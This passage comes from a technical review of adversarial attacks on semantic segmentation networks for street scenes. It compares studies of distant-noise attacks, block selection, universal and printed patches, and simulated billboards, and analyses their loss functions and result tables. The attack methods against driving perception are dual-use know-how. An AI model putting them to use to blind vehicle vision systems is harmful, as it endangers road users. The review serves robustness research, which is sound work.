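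| Network | mIoU without attack | No margin | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels | Other labels kept at 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 0.66 | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| DRN | 0.64 | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% | 99% |
| DANet | 0.67 | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% | 98% |
| PSPNet | 0.73 | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% | 98% |
| PSANet | 0.72 | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% | 98% |
| U-Net | 0.34 | 89% | 70% | 60% | 47% | 96% |

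A gap of 50 pixels between the altered area and the target, about a tenth of the image's height, almost completely protects FCN. In PSPNet and PSANet, most target pixels still take the attacker's label at a gap of 100 pixels, and in PSANet nearly half do at 150 pixels.

The rates count only pixels that took the label the attacker wanted, but many others changed to a different wrong label. At 100 pixels, 97% of the target pixels in PSANet and 86% in PSPNet lost their original label. The attack therefore erases more of the objects than the rates in the table indicate, although pixels with an unplanned label make the result less plausible as an empty street.

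Nakka and Salzmann also ran the distance test with an ℓ2 cap. At 100 pixels, PSANet again had a high rate (66%), FCN and DRN had low rates (2% and 3%), and DANet fell in between (26%). For PSPNet, the published table gives 23%, but the preprint's supplement gives 56%. The published value equals PSPNet's ℓ∞ result at 150 pixels, so it may be a copying error. PSPNet's ℓ∞ figures are the same in both sources, so they are safer to use.

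### What the distance test leaves open

The rates in the table decline because a larger margin both moves the noise further away and leaves less area for it. The images are 512 pixels high, so a margin of 150 pixels above and below a car in the middle of the picture rules out more than 300 pixels in every column the car occupies. Nakka and Salzmann did not hold the area constant, so their test doesn't isolate the effect of distance. The comparison between networks at a given distance is more reliable, since they all face nearly the same restriction.

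The noise in the distance test was also strong. At a distance of 100 pixels, the largest change to any pixel value averaged between 0.25 of the full range for PSANet and 0.47 for U-Net, or 64 to 120 levels on the 0–255 scale, according to the supplement. Most pixels changed by less, but a viewer would probably notice the noise. Nakka and Salzmann describe their perturbations as imperceptible, which is reasonable for the lowest caps in the first test. They did not report a distance test at the 2.5-level cap, so the evidence for faint noise applies only to noise that may touch the objects' edges.

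The attack kept most other labels intact. Nakka and Salzmann report an overall share of more than 98%, and the supplement's values for individual networks range from 95% to 100%, with the lowest for U-Net. In PSPNet, the share fell from 99% to 97% as the margin grew from 50 to 150 pixels, and the success rate also fell. FCN kept 100% of its other labels at 100 pixels because the noise changed no labels anywhere.

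These shares also cover the perturbed area. That area lies outside the target region, so the preservation term applies to it, and the network must still label a building covered in noise as a building. This is stricter than the usual requirement for an adversarial patch, where the attacker may not care how the network labels the patch itself.

### Choosing which areas to alter

An attacker with access to the street would like to know which few surfaces matter most. Nakka and Salzmann search for them by dividing the static area into *T* rectangular blocks and adding a term to the objective that makes it expensive to use many blocks:

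$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \lambda_2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|M_t\odot\delta\|_2+\lambda_1\|\delta\|_2^2+\mathcal{J}(\delta)$$

Here $M_t$ is the mask of block *t*, and $\mathcal{J}(\delta)$ is the earlier attack objective, including the preservation term. The first term, for group sparsity, adds up the length of the noise vector in each block. The second term keeps the overall noise small.

The group-sparsity term adds up the length of the noise in each block, so for the same sum of squares it is smaller when the noise is concentrated in a few blocks. For example, if the attacker spreads the noise evenly over four blocks, with length 1 in each, the sum of squares and the sum of lengths are both 4. If the attacker puts all the noise into one block with length 2, the sum of squares is still 4, but the sum of lengths is only 2.

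The term can also push the noise in a block to exactly zero. Reducing the magnitude of a block's noise by a small amount lowers the penalty equally whether the noise is strong or weak, so noise remains only in blocks where it contributes enough to the attack. With a squared penalty, the same reduction lowers the penalty less as the noise gets weaker, so useless blocks tend to retain a little noise.

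The search has two stages:

1. Solve the full problem with a large weight on the group-sparsity term ($\lambda_2$ = 100 for Cityscapes, with blocks 60 pixels high and 120 wide) and rank the blocks by the length of their noise.
2. Keep the highest-ranked blocks until they fill the permitted share of the static area, set $\lambda_2$ to zero and optimise the noise again inside those blocks only.

The second stage matters because the noise from the first stage relied on all the blocks together. Fischer and colleagues had no such step when they deleted the noise outside the pedestrians.

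Nakka and Salzmann ran the search on Cityscapes and on 250 images from PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 object classes and one background class. On PASCAL VOC the attacker alters the background and tries to turn all objects into background. The table gives the targeted regional success rate for each share of the alterable area:

| Network and data | 25% altered | 15% altered | 10% altered | 5% altered |
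|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, Cityscapes | 12% | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| DRN, Cityscapes | 23% | 13% | 9% | 4.5% |
| DANet, Cityscapes | 64% | 43% | 30% | 21% |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 70% | 54% | 42% | 21% |
| PSANet, Cityscapes | 78% | 71% | 64% | 44% |
| FCN, PASCAL VOC | 32% | 27% | 22% | 12% |
| PSANet, PASCAL VOC | 68% | 77% | 80% | 69% |

The main PASCAL VOC table in the 2019 preprint mistakenly repeats the Cityscapes values for FCN and PSANet, which the 2020 conference version corrects. With the corrected values, FCN no longer looks nearly immune on PASCAL VOC, since 12% of its target pixels take the background label even when the attacker alters only 5% of the background.

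On PASCAL VOC, the attack on PSANet works better with 10% of the background than with 25%. This is odd because the larger selection contains the same top-ranked blocks, so an attacker could reuse the noise from the smaller one. The lower rate at 25% must therefore come from where the optimiser stopped. The supplement shows that the optimiser also used weaker noise at 25%, with a largest change of 0.07 compared with 0.13 at 5%, so the figures are best read as minimum rates.

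Nakka and Salzmann's results are weaker than their conclusion that an attacker could add a small sticker at a static position and "essentially make dynamic objects disappear". The static area covers at most 92% of these images, so altering 5% of it changes at most about 24,000 pixels, or three blocks, each nearly as large as the pedestrian in the earlier example. With this much altered, 44% of the target pixels took the attacker's label in PSANet, the network with the highest rate, and 70% changed in some way. The attack fits both the blocks and the noise to a single image file, and the search doesn't require a minimum distance from the objects, so the chosen blocks may lie right beside them.

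### One patch for all images

Nakka and Salzmann trained their universal patch to target every label in the image, so the rates below cover the whole output, including the pixels under the patch. A patch covering 2.3% of a Cityscapes image changed 60% of all labels in PSANet, 11% in PSPNet, 10% in DANet, 8% in DRN and 4% in FCN. A patch covering 9% changed 90%, 83%, 42%, 28% and 18% in the same networks, respectively.

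In FCN, the damage stays in or near the patch, and up to half of the 18% of labels that change could belong to the patch's own pixels. In PSPNet, a patch covering 9% of the image changes labels across most of the scene. Nakka and Salzmann say an attacker can damage both PSANet and PSPNet by altering 2.3% of the image, but a patch of that size changes a large share of the labels only in PSANet.

On PASCAL VOC, the difference between PSANet and FCN depends on the size of the patch. A patch covering 1% of the image changed 4% of the labels in PSANet and 6% in FCN, so PSANet, which uses more context, did slightly better. At 2.3% of the image, the results were nearly equal, at 8% for PSANet and 7% for FCN. Only larger patches produced a wide gap, and one covering 9% of the image changed 56% of the labels in PSANet and 20% in FCN. Long-range connections evidently don't help every attack, and the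 weak signal from a single fixed patch may have too little effect on images it wasn't made for.

### Does the use of context cause the weakness?

Nakka and Salzmann argue that the same design features that make newer networks accurate also make them vulnerable. Part of this is true by definition, since noise outside a pixel's receptive field can't change its predicted label. It is unclear whether the differences in the table come from the context modules or from other features of the networks.

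The best evidence comes from FCN, PSPNet and PSANet. All three models come from PSANet's developers and use the same 50-layer backbone, the part of the network that extracts features. The main difference is that PSPNet and PSANet add context modules after the backbone, while FCN has none. At 100 pixels, the success rates are 60% for PSPNet, 65% for PSANet and 0% for FCN. The context modules are the most likely explanation for this gap, but there are also some differences in training. According to the supplement, the developers trained this FCN together with PSANet, with an additional auxiliary loss.

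The other networks are harder to compare. According to the main text, DANet shares the same backbone, but the supplement lists a 101-layer version, and DRN has a 22-layer one. The gap between DANet (10%) and PSANet (47%) at 150 pixels could be due to their different forms of attention, backbone depth or training.

Nakka and Salzmann also claim more broadly that more accurate networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks, but their own results contradict this as a general rule. DANet and FCN have almost the same mIoU, 0.67 and 0.66, but their success rates at 100 pixels are 43% and 0%. U-Net is by far the least accurate network in the table, yet it is about as vulnerable at a distance as PSPNet and PSANet. It shrinks the image in stages to capture a wider area before restoring the resolution, so its vulnerability fits the explanation based on context, not the one based on accuracy.

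The U-Net results are imperfect evidence, though. Nakka and Salzmann had to train the network themselves, and it reached an mIoU of 33.7%, so its labels were probably close to switching at many pixels. With the faintest noise in the first test, capped at 0.001, the attack succeeded at 20% of the target pixels in U-Net, compared with 5% in FCN and 14% in PSANet. Fragile labels could explain why the damage was so large, but they can't alone explain damage from 100 pixels away, because the effect of the noise must still reach the target pixels.

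These experiments support the claim that long-range connections make distant attacks possible. Because they vary the whole network, they don't establish how much of the damage each type of connection adds. A more direct test would keep the network and training procedure fixed and vary only the range of the context module. If vulnerability to distant attacks rose with that range while accuracy and noise stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that the longer range causes the vulnerability.

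### Measuring accuracy inside and outside the altered area

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues studied the same problem with more models and a different measure. They tested 14 versions of seven network designs on the 500 validation images of Cityscapes. Two are versions of SegFormer, a transformer. The other 12, which they class as convolutional, are versions of PSPNet, DeepLabV3, BiSeNet, DDRNet, PIDNet and ICNet, most of them built for speed.

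The measure splits pixel accuracy by location. If *M* marks the altered pixels, *x′* is the altered image and $y_i$ is the true label of pixel *i*, then for each image

$$A_{\text{in}}=\frac{\sum_i M_i\,\mathbf{1}[f_i(x')=y_i]}{\sum_i M_i},\qquad A_{\text{out}}=\frac{\sum_i (1-M_i)\,\mathbf{1}[f_i(x')=y_i]}{\sum_i (1-M_i)}$$

The expression $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. The first ratio is the accuracy inside the altered area and the second the accuracy outside it. Both are averages over the images. Dividing by the size of each area makes a small square comparable with the large remainder. To compare models with different starting points, Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues also compute the relative corruption error, the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

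$$\text{RCE}=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{attacked}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

If accuracy outside the square falls from 0.74 to 0.50, the relative error is about 0.32.

Unlike the regional success rate of Nakka and Salzmann, these measures use the true labels, so they also count errors that the network makes without an attack. For attacks, Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues report only the accuracy outside the square, because nearly every model's accuracy inside it drops to almost zero. The attacker tries to change all labels, inside and outside the square, and the loss has no preservation term. The results therefore show how far damage can spread, but not whether an attacker could confine it to a chosen pedestrian.

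### Why a single attack understates the damage

The usual attack follows the gradient of one loss summed over all target pixels. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues argue that this combines many goals, some of which conflict. They illustrate this by altering a square of 100 by 100 pixels in the centre of an image. Attacks on the road, the sky and the cars produced three different patterns of errors. An attack on all the pixels at once produced output much like that of the attack on the road. They suggest that road pixels may have dominated the optimisation because they were the most numerous.

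Conflicts also arise within a class. In a second example, an attack on all car pixels changed only some of them. A second run targeted only the unchanged car pixels, and its new noise changed some of those. A third run changed still more.

One explanation is that the cross-entropy loss, as in the attacks that hide pedestrians, still produces a gradient at pixels where the attack has already succeeded. In an untargeted attack, those pixels contribute the most, because the gradient grows as the correct class loses probability. Much of each step therefore goes toward pixels that are already misclassified. If the fooled pixels are dropped from the loss, the gradient comes only from pixels that the attack has not yet fooled.

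The method that Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues propose, region-aware multi-attack analysis, applies this idea repeatedly to the whole image:

1. Run the network on the clean image and mark every pixel with a correct label. These pixels form the first target region.
2. Start from the clean image and compute noise for the chosen square with PGD, using only the pixels in the target region for the loss.
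3. Run the network on the altered image and find the target pixels that are now wrong.
4. Record their wrong labels in a cumulative label map and remove them from the target region.
5. Return to step 2 with the smaller target region and compute new noise for the same square.
6. After the planned number of attacks, compare the cumulative map with the true labels.

Suppose ten pixels outside the square have correct labels. The first attack changes six of those labels. The second concentrates on the other four pixels and changes the labels of two, while some of the first six return to their correct labels. The cumulative map still shows eight errors because it includes every pixel mislabeled under at least one perturbation.

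With a square of 200 by 200 pixels, a cap of 16 levels and 50 steps per attack, the SegFormer models' relative error outside the square rose from about 0.6 after one attack to about 0.95 after five. For a model with a clean accuracy of 0.74, that means an accuracy of 0.04 instead of 0.30. A researcher who stopped after the first attack would have considerably overestimated the model's robustness.

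The cumulative map combines the errors from several altered images, so the network never produces it as an output, and no attacker can show the camera all of those images at once. An accuracy of 0.04 means that almost every pixel is vulnerable to some noise pattern in the square, but different pixels may need different patterns. A region-specific attack that hides a pedestrian needs a single perturbation that changes the pedestrian's pixels together, and the cumulative map can't show whether one exists.

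The repeated attack also gets more computing time in this comparison, because its five attacks of 50 steps total 250 steps, while the single attack uses 50. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues tested three attacks with up to 200 or 250 steps and found that longer attacks also did more damage. They still used 50 steps for most tests to save time, and consider that enough for comparing models. Even the repeated attack therefore probably underestimates the worst case for each pixel.

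### Convolutional networks and transformers

In the main comparison, Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues placed the square at the centre of the image and ran three attacks of 50 steps each. The journal article shows the results as bars. The 2025 preprint, *Benchmarking the Spatial Robustness of DNNs via Natural and Adversarial Localized Corruptions*, prints the values for ten of the models. The table gives the accuracy outside the square before and after the attacks, with a cap of 16 levels:

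| Model | Square of 100 × 100 pixels | Square of 200 × 200 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B1 (transformer) | 0.73 → 0.25 | 0.74 → 0.10 |
| SegFormer-B0 (transformer) | 0.71 → 0.31 | 0.72 → 0.11 |
| PSPNet | 0.74 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.11 |
| DDRNet-23-Slim | 0.71 → 0.50 | 0.72 → 0.24 |
| PIDNet-M | 0.71 → 0.51 | 0.72 → 0.27 |
| ICNet | 0.66 → 0.49 | 0.67 → 0.33 |
| DeepLabV3-MobileNet | 0.67 → 0.51 | 0.68 → 0.33 |
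| BiSeNet-X39 | 0.61 → 0.48 | 0.62 → 0.32 |
| BiSeNet-R101 | 0.74 → 0.58 | 0.75 → 0.42 |
| DeepLabV3-ResNet | 0.72 → 0.58 | 0.73 → 0.43 |

With the small square, the SegFormer models lose more than half of their accuracy outside the square, while the convolutional models lose between a fifth and a third. A square of this size would cover 1.9% of the image at the resolution Nakka and Salzmann used, 512 by 1024 pixels. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues attribute the transformers' losses to global attention, and the greater robustness of DeepLabV3-ResNet to the limited receptive field of convolutions.

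That contrast is less clear with the large square. PSPNet now falls as far as SegFormer, to 0.11, while DeepLabV3-ResNet retains 0.43. The convolutional models differ more from one another than PSPNet differs from a transformer. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues point out that the convolutional models they tested also use non-convolutional mechanisms to take in wider context. The results therefore fit Nakka and Salzmann's account, in which how far a network's connections reach matters more than whether it is a transformer. They are also weak evidence about transformers in general, because both transformers in the study share one design.

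The square's position had only a modest effect. Noise in the centre should harm a convolutional network most, because it lies within the receptive fields of the most output pixels. When Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues moved the large square to the bottom-left corner, the transformers were generally less sensitive than the convolutional models, but even for BiSeNet-R101 and PSPNet the relative error fell by only about 0.05 and 0.06. An attack limited to the edge of the scene would therefore be almost as effective against these models.

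Natural disturbances produced the opposite ranking. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues divided each image into squares of 256 by 256 pixels, gave each square a 50% chance of corruption, and applied artificial snow, brightness changes or random noise at several strengths. The contrast was clearest under the strongest random noise. SegFormer-B1's accuracy fell from 80.9% on clean images to 42.2% inside the corrupted squares and 77.7% outside them, while DeepLabV3-ResNet's fell from 80.6% to 16.3% inside and 58.1% outside. Under snow and brightness changes, there was no clear winner inside the squares, but the transformers usually did better outside them at the higher strengths.

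Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues believe that global attention also explains this result, because it lets a transformer use features from the clean parts of the image when other parts are unreadable. The same mechanism can have both effects because random noise is unrelated to the network's gradients, so its influences on a distant pixel largely cancel out. An attacker chooses the noise so that these influences add up. Passing a test with snow or sensor noise therefore doesn't show that a network will withstand an attack, even if the disturbance covers half the image and the attack covers only a small square.

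### Combining two networks

Since the two groups have opposite strengths, Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues tried averaging their outputs. Their ensemble is

$$g_\gamma=\gamma f_1+(1-\gamma)f_2$$

where $f_1$ gives the class probabilities of a convolutional model and $f_2$ those of a SegFormer. They paired four convolutional models (two versions of DeepLabV3, BiSeNet-R101 and DDRNet-23) with each of the two SegFormers, which makes eight ensembles, and varied the weight γ from 0 to 1. They ran five attacks with a cap of 16 levels on each ensemble as a whole, so the attacker had the gradients of both networks. That is the right test, because noise computed for only one of the two would have made the combination look safer than it is.

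They compared each ensemble with the single network that handled each threat better. For random noise over half the image, this was SegFormer, with accuracy measured inside the noisy squares. For attacks, it was the convolutional model, with accuracy measured outside the altered square. They report that at a weight of about 0.4, the ensemble largely kept the convolutional model's robustness to attacks and made far fewer errors under random noise. The effect was clearest with the DeepLabV3 models. With a well-chosen weight, the ensemble was also slightly more accurate on clean images than the better of the two networks.

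The article doesn't make clear which network should receive the weight of 0.4. By the formula, a higher γ gives more weight to the convolutional model and should make the ensemble more robust to attacks. But according to the text, a higher γ makes the ensemble more robust to natural noise and less robust to attacks. Anyone who wants to use the method would have to repeat the measurement. The results also appear only as curves.

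Even at the best weight, the ensemble has the same limits as the model used as the standard. DeepLabV3-ResNet, one of the most robust models in the comparison, drops from 0.73 to 0.43 outside the large square after only three attacks. An ensemble that matches it under attack still loses at least two fifths of its accuracy in areas the attacker did not alter, and it must run two networks on every frame.

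## Patches tested digitally, in simulators and in print

An attacker who can alter only the scene will usually rely on an adversarial patch. Studies disagree on whether a patch can change the labels at a chosen place some distance away. Mirsky (2023), in *IPatch*, reports success rates of up to 93% for patches aimed at a remote part of the image. Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, conclude that the damage often stays close to the patch. Their experiments differ in ways that bear directly on the question:

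| | Mirsky | Rossolini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values in the patch | No limit | Only values that a real image can hold |
| Goal | One chosen class in one chosen region | Mostly any wrong label anywhere outside the patch |
| Labels outside the target region | Ignored | Kept in the targeted tests; otherwise the whole image is the target |
| Images | CamVid, 360 × 480 pixels | Cityscapes at 1024 × 2048 pixels, a driving simulator and a real street |
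| Main measure | Share of attacks that relabel at least 80% of the target | mIoU, outside the patch on Cityscapes |

### Training over random transformations

Both studies use expectation over transformation, which trains one patch on many altered copies of many images. It works much like PGD, but at every step the attacker pastes the patch into a batch of training images at random positions and sizes and sums the gradients over the batch. If the patch is meant for use outside an image file, the attacker also varies its brightness and contrast and adds noise. After each step, the attacker clips any value outside the range of a real image to the nearest value inside it, though Mirsky omits the clipping.

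Each training batch places the patch at a different position, so training does little to reinforce a pattern that works only at one exact position. The resulting patch is more reliable but weaker, since a pattern that works everywhere is rarely the best one for any single image.

Mirsky found that training sometimes stalled when the patch could appear anywhere from the start. Starting at one position and gradually widening the range solved this. In a test with 70,000 images from BDD100K, Mirsky widened the range by one pixel whenever the success rate reached 25%. The range reached its full 500 pixels after an hour, and the method soon outperformed ordinary training by 35%.

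### Placing a chosen label at a distance

Mirsky's attack tries to make the network predict a chosen class in a small region, such as pavement in the middle of the road. In the notation used here, the patch solves

$$P^*=\arg\min_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,s}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(A(x,P,l,s))\odot m,\ t\big)\Big]$$

$A(x,P,l,s)$ is the image *x* with the patch *P* pasted in at position *l* and size *s*, and 𝔼 is the average over images, positions and sizes. The mask *m* contains ones only for the wanted class in the target region. The wanted pattern *t* equals *m* if the attacker wants to fill the region with that class. For street scenes, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

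The mask excludes all other pixels from the calculation, so the objective has no term for preserving their labels. A patch that made the network label the whole street as pavement would fully satisfy the objective.

Mirsky trained 37 networks on CamVid. They combine eight encoders, which extract features from the image, with five architectures that turn the features into a label map: FPN, Unet++, Linknet, PSPNet and PAN. An attack succeeds if the network assigns the wanted class to at least 80% of the target region. A success rate of 93% therefore means that 93% of the attacks reached this threshold, whereas a regional success rate is a percentage of pixels. Mirsky left out images in which the target region already had the wanted class.

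The first experiment attacked the most accurate network, an FPN, training a new patch for three minutes for each image. The target was the centre of the image, which the network had labelled as building in 0.3% of the clean images and as tree in none. The patches made the network label the centre as building in 65% of attacks and as tree in 50%. Many patches were still improving when the time ran out.

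Larger patches worked better, and the gain was roughly linear. A patch had to be about 60 to 75 pixels wide to fool the network, and at 100 pixels nearly all attacks succeeded. If the patches were square, they covered 2% to 3% of the image at 60 to 75 pixels and almost 6% at 100 pixels.

The attack remained highly effective for all classes until the patch had moved about 62% of the way from the target. Beyond that, it became much less effective for tree and sky. Mirsky attributes the drop to the bottom-right corner of the image, which has few features associated with trees or sky. The patch depends on its surroundings, and it could not produce a remote object on a blank image.

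The results also depended on the target's size and position. The attack changed large targets unevenly. To change an area of 20 by 20 pixels, targeting an area three times as large helped, because the attack mostly extends regions that already have the intended class. Road labels were easy to produce almost anywhere below the horizon, but building labels were hard to produce at the top centre of the image, where buildings rarely appear.

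In the second experiment, Mirsky trained one patch per class to work at any position in the bottom-right quadrant and at widths of 50 to 80 pixels. On new images, the patch for buildings succeeded 25% of the time, well below the 65% for patches made for single images. The patch for cars did not work on new images. For trees, the article gives a rate of "0.98%", but it also says the patch learned stronger tactics from training on many images, which makes sense only if the figure is 0.98, or 98%.

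The highest figure, 93%, is an average over four classes and depends on the network under attack. It presumably comes from the third experiment, which compared 32 networks using ten images per class and three minutes of training per image. Each network's average would then be based on at most 40 attacks, each using a patch made for a single image. The 93% figure is a poor estimate of how often one poster would work when seen from a moving car.

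Mirsky also gives two different rates for patches applied to networks they were not made for, "up to 25.3%" in the introduction and 11% to 37% in the results section. The first may be an average, but Mirsky doesn't say so, so the range in the results is safer to use. Mirsky argues that even these rates are dangerous because a car's camera records at least 30 frames per second. But successive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that fails on one will often fail on the next, and the extra frames raise its chance of success less than independent attempts would.

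### Unlimited pixel values and a visible patch

Without clipping, a patch can contain values brighter than white or darker than black, which no printer or screen can reproduce and an ordinary image file can't store. In the 2023 article, Mirsky explains that the aim was to study how far a patch's influence can reach, and leaves patches with clipping to future work. The 2021 preprint, also by Mirsky, has the same headline rate in its abstract but no such qualification.

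The missing limit on input values matters because a patch affects a distant label through a long chain of calculations, each of which may weaken its signal, and larger input values can compensate for that loss. The experiments therefore show that a patch can influence a distant target, but not that a patch restricted to real colours could do so equally well.

An experiment on image classifiers suggests that clipped patches mostly act locally. In *Carpet-bombing patch*, Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022) optimised a patch in the top-left corner of the image to disturb ResNet-50's features as much as possible. The patch mainly changed nearby features, while faint noise over the whole image changed features everywhere. The patch still reduced the classifier's accuracy from 76% to 0.7%. A classifier combines the features from all positions into one answer, so a strong local disturbance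 can be enough to change it. A segmentation network labels each position separately, so the damage spreads further only if something else, such as a context module, carries it.

The other limit is that Mirsky's patches also changed labels outside the target, and were clearly visible in the label map as a block of wrong labels. When the attack also aimed to keep the original labels everywhere else, which amounts to adding a preservation term, the patches had less influence on remote locations. Mirsky gives no figures for this reduction. The high rates were therefore achieved without trying to preserve the labels outside the target, which is half of the definition of a region-specific attack.

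### Patches on driving images

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022), Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues tested patches on image files, in a simulator and on a printed billboard. Rossolini and colleagues extended this work with pairs of patches and targeted attacks. Both papers focus on ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet, which are fast enough to use in a moving car.

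Their loss leaves out the pixels under the patch and divides the others into two groups, those with correct labels and those the network already mislabels. The attacker follows the combined gradient

$$g=\gamma\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{correct}}}{\|\nabla L_{\text{correct}}\|_2}+(1-\gamma)\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{wrong}}}{\|\nabla L_{\text{wrong}}\|_2}$$

$L_{\text{correct}}$ and $L_{\text{wrong}}$ are the cross-entropy sums over the two groups. Dividing each gradient by its length prevents the pixels that are already wrong from dominating the step. The weight γ can be fixed or can equal the share of pixels that are still correct. If it equals that share and 80% of the labels outside the patch are correct, γ is 0.8 and the attack concentrates on those pixels. As more labels change, γ falls and the attack shifts towards making the existing errors more stable. On Cityscapes, this loss did more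 damage than ordinary cross-entropy at every tested value of γ.

Rossolini and colleagues trained each patch on 250 Cityscapes images and tested it on the 500 validation images. The patch stayed near the centre, with small random shifts and a size between 80% and 120% of the original. The table gives the mIoU outside the patch, first with a patch of random colours and then with the optimised one:

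| Network | 150 × 300 pixels (2.1% of the image) | 200 × 400 pixels (3.8%) | 300 × 600 pixels (8.6%) | Two patches, 8.6% in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.76 → 0.62 | 0.75 → 0.55 | 0.75 → 0.43 | 0.68 → 0.21 |
| BiSeNet | 0.67 → 0.48 | 0.67 → 0.32 | 0.65 → 0.22 | 0.60 → 0.20 |
| DDRNet | 0.77 → 0.70 | 0.77 → 0.63 | 0.76 → 0.53 | 0.72 → 0.35 |

Any object pasted into a scene hides part of it and disturbs the labels around it, and the comparison with random patches measures this effect. The effect is small here, so the optimised pattern causes most of the loss.

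Even losses this large can be compatible with damage that stays near the patch, because mIoU gives each of the 19 classes the same weight. If a patch at the centre spoils the labels of a few small, distant objects, several classes can lose much of their score while most of the road and sky keep their labels. But mIoU doesn't show where the errors are, and the conclusion that they cluster around the patch rests mainly on example outputs, not on error rates at measured distances.

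### Removing one class with a patch

The targeted tests come closer to a region-specific attack. Rossolini and colleagues gave the attacker a false label map that changes only one class. For pedestrians and cars, they used the nearest-neighbour rule of Fischer and colleagues. The attacker used two patches with a combined area of 8.6% of the image, because a single patch rarely succeeded. The table shows the intersection over union (IoU) of the attacked class before and after optimisation:

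| Attack | ICNet | BiSeNet | DDRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patches for each image: remove pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.19 | 0.56 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.26 |
| New patches for each image: remove cars | 0.86 → 0.45 | 0.86 → 0.44 | 0.90 → 0.30 |
| New patches for each image: turn road into pavement | 0.96 → 0.81 | 0.96 → 0.07 | 0.97 → 0.00 |
| Same patches for all images: remove pedestrians | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.85 → 0.70 | 0.89 → 0.88 |
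| Same patches for all images: turn road into pavement | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.98 → 0.37 | 0.98 → 0.12 |

Patches made for a single image removed much of the pedestrian class, but using the same patches for all images had almost no effect on pedestrians in ICNet and DDRNet. Rossolini and colleagues point out that pedestrians vary in position and appearance between images, so one pattern has to work across all these variations. Road occupies much the same area in most street scenes, which may explain why the attack worked so well at making DDRNet label road as pavement.

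The results are only partial evidence of a region-specific attack, because the IoU of the attacked class doesn't show how many other labels stayed the same. They suggest that hiding a pedestrian with a realistic patch is much harder than Mirsky's headline rate implies. The tasks differ, however, because Mirsky mostly added a class to a small region, while these attacks had to remove every pedestrian in the image.

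### How many label maps a patch can produce

In *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Kontár and Horváth (2022) ask whether a small patch can produce any label map the attacker chooses. In one of their Cityscapes examples, a 2-by-2-pixel patch on the headlamp of a parked car changed the labels DeepLabV3 assigned to 7,461 pixels. In another, a patch removed a pedestrian from the output.

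They argue that such a patch still can't produce arbitrary maps. In their proof, they count the network's linear regions, which are the parts of the input space where it acts as a linear function. By this count, an attacker with a 2 by 2 patch could freely determine the labels of at most 21 by 21 pixels in DeepLabV3.

The proof has a gap. It assumes that a label can change only when the input moves from one linear region to another, but a purely linear classifier has a single region and still gives different labels to different inputs. A simpler count supports the conclusion. Each pixel of a colour image usually holds three values from 0 to 255, so a patch of *n* pixels at a fixed place in a given image has $256^{3n}$ possible contents. It can't produce more label maps than that. With 19 classes, an area of *k* pixels has $19^k$ possible maps, so full control over the area requires

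$$k\le\frac{3n\,\log 256}{\log 19}\approx 5.6\,n$$

With a 2 by 2 patch, the attacker can freely choose the labels of at most 22 pixels. This limit doesn't protect a pedestrian, because the attacker needs only one suitable segmentation map, not every possible one. Kontár and Horváth state the same caveat about their result.

### Billboards in a simulator

Nesti et al. and Rossolini et al. then used the driving simulator CARLA, which provides the exact position and orientation of the camera and of a virtual roadside billboard. These data make a scene-specific attack possible, in which the attacker calculates where the billboard's corners fall in each training image and warps the patch to fit. The attacker therefore trains the patch on views that a car would really have of the billboard, instead of on random positions and sizes.

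Rossolini and colleagues optimised the patches on 150 images per scene. They then loaded each finished patch into the simulator, attached it to a billboard and recorded 100 new images, so the simulator rendered the patch along with the rest of the scene. Each patch measured 3.75 by 7.5 metres. The three numbers in each cell are the mIoU with a random patch, with a patch trained at random positions and with a scene-specific patch:

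| Network and number of billboards | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet, one | 0.51 / 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.64 / 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.63 / 0.59 / 0.59 |
| ICNet, two | 0.43 / 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.58 / 0.57 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 0.61 / 0.54 |
| BiSeNet, one | 0.44 / 0.36 / 0.31 | 0.60 / 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.46 / 0.45 |
| BiSeNet, two | 0.39 / 0.37 / 0.23 | 0.55 / 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.44 / 0.43 / 0.42 |
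| DDRNet, one | 0.51 / 0.46 / 0.46 | 0.62 / 0.52 / 0.49 | 0.65 / 0.58 / 0.59 |
| DDRNet, two | 0.48 / 0.48 / 0.39 | 0.58 / 0.57 / 0.47 | 0.66 / 0.66 / 0.58 |

With one billboard, the scene-specific patch lowered the mIoU by 0.02 to 0.06 in seven of the nine cases and by 0.13 in the other two. Two billboards, with twice the total patch area, lowered it more in most cases. With two billboards, scene-specific patches lowered the mIoU more than randomly placed ones in every comparison. With one billboard, they did so in four of the nine comparisons, tied in four and lowered it less in one. Rossolini and colleagues nevertheless write that scene-specific patches outperform randomly placed ones in every setting.

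Unlike the Cityscapes results, these values include the pixels of the patch. The random patch covers the same area, so the differences still show the effect of the pattern. But some of the extra errors may be on the billboard, so the damage outside it could be even smaller than the values in the table.

*Adversarial Manhole* (2024) also reports effective attacks in simulated driving, using patches that look like manhole covers.

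### A poster in the street and a patch on a cylinder

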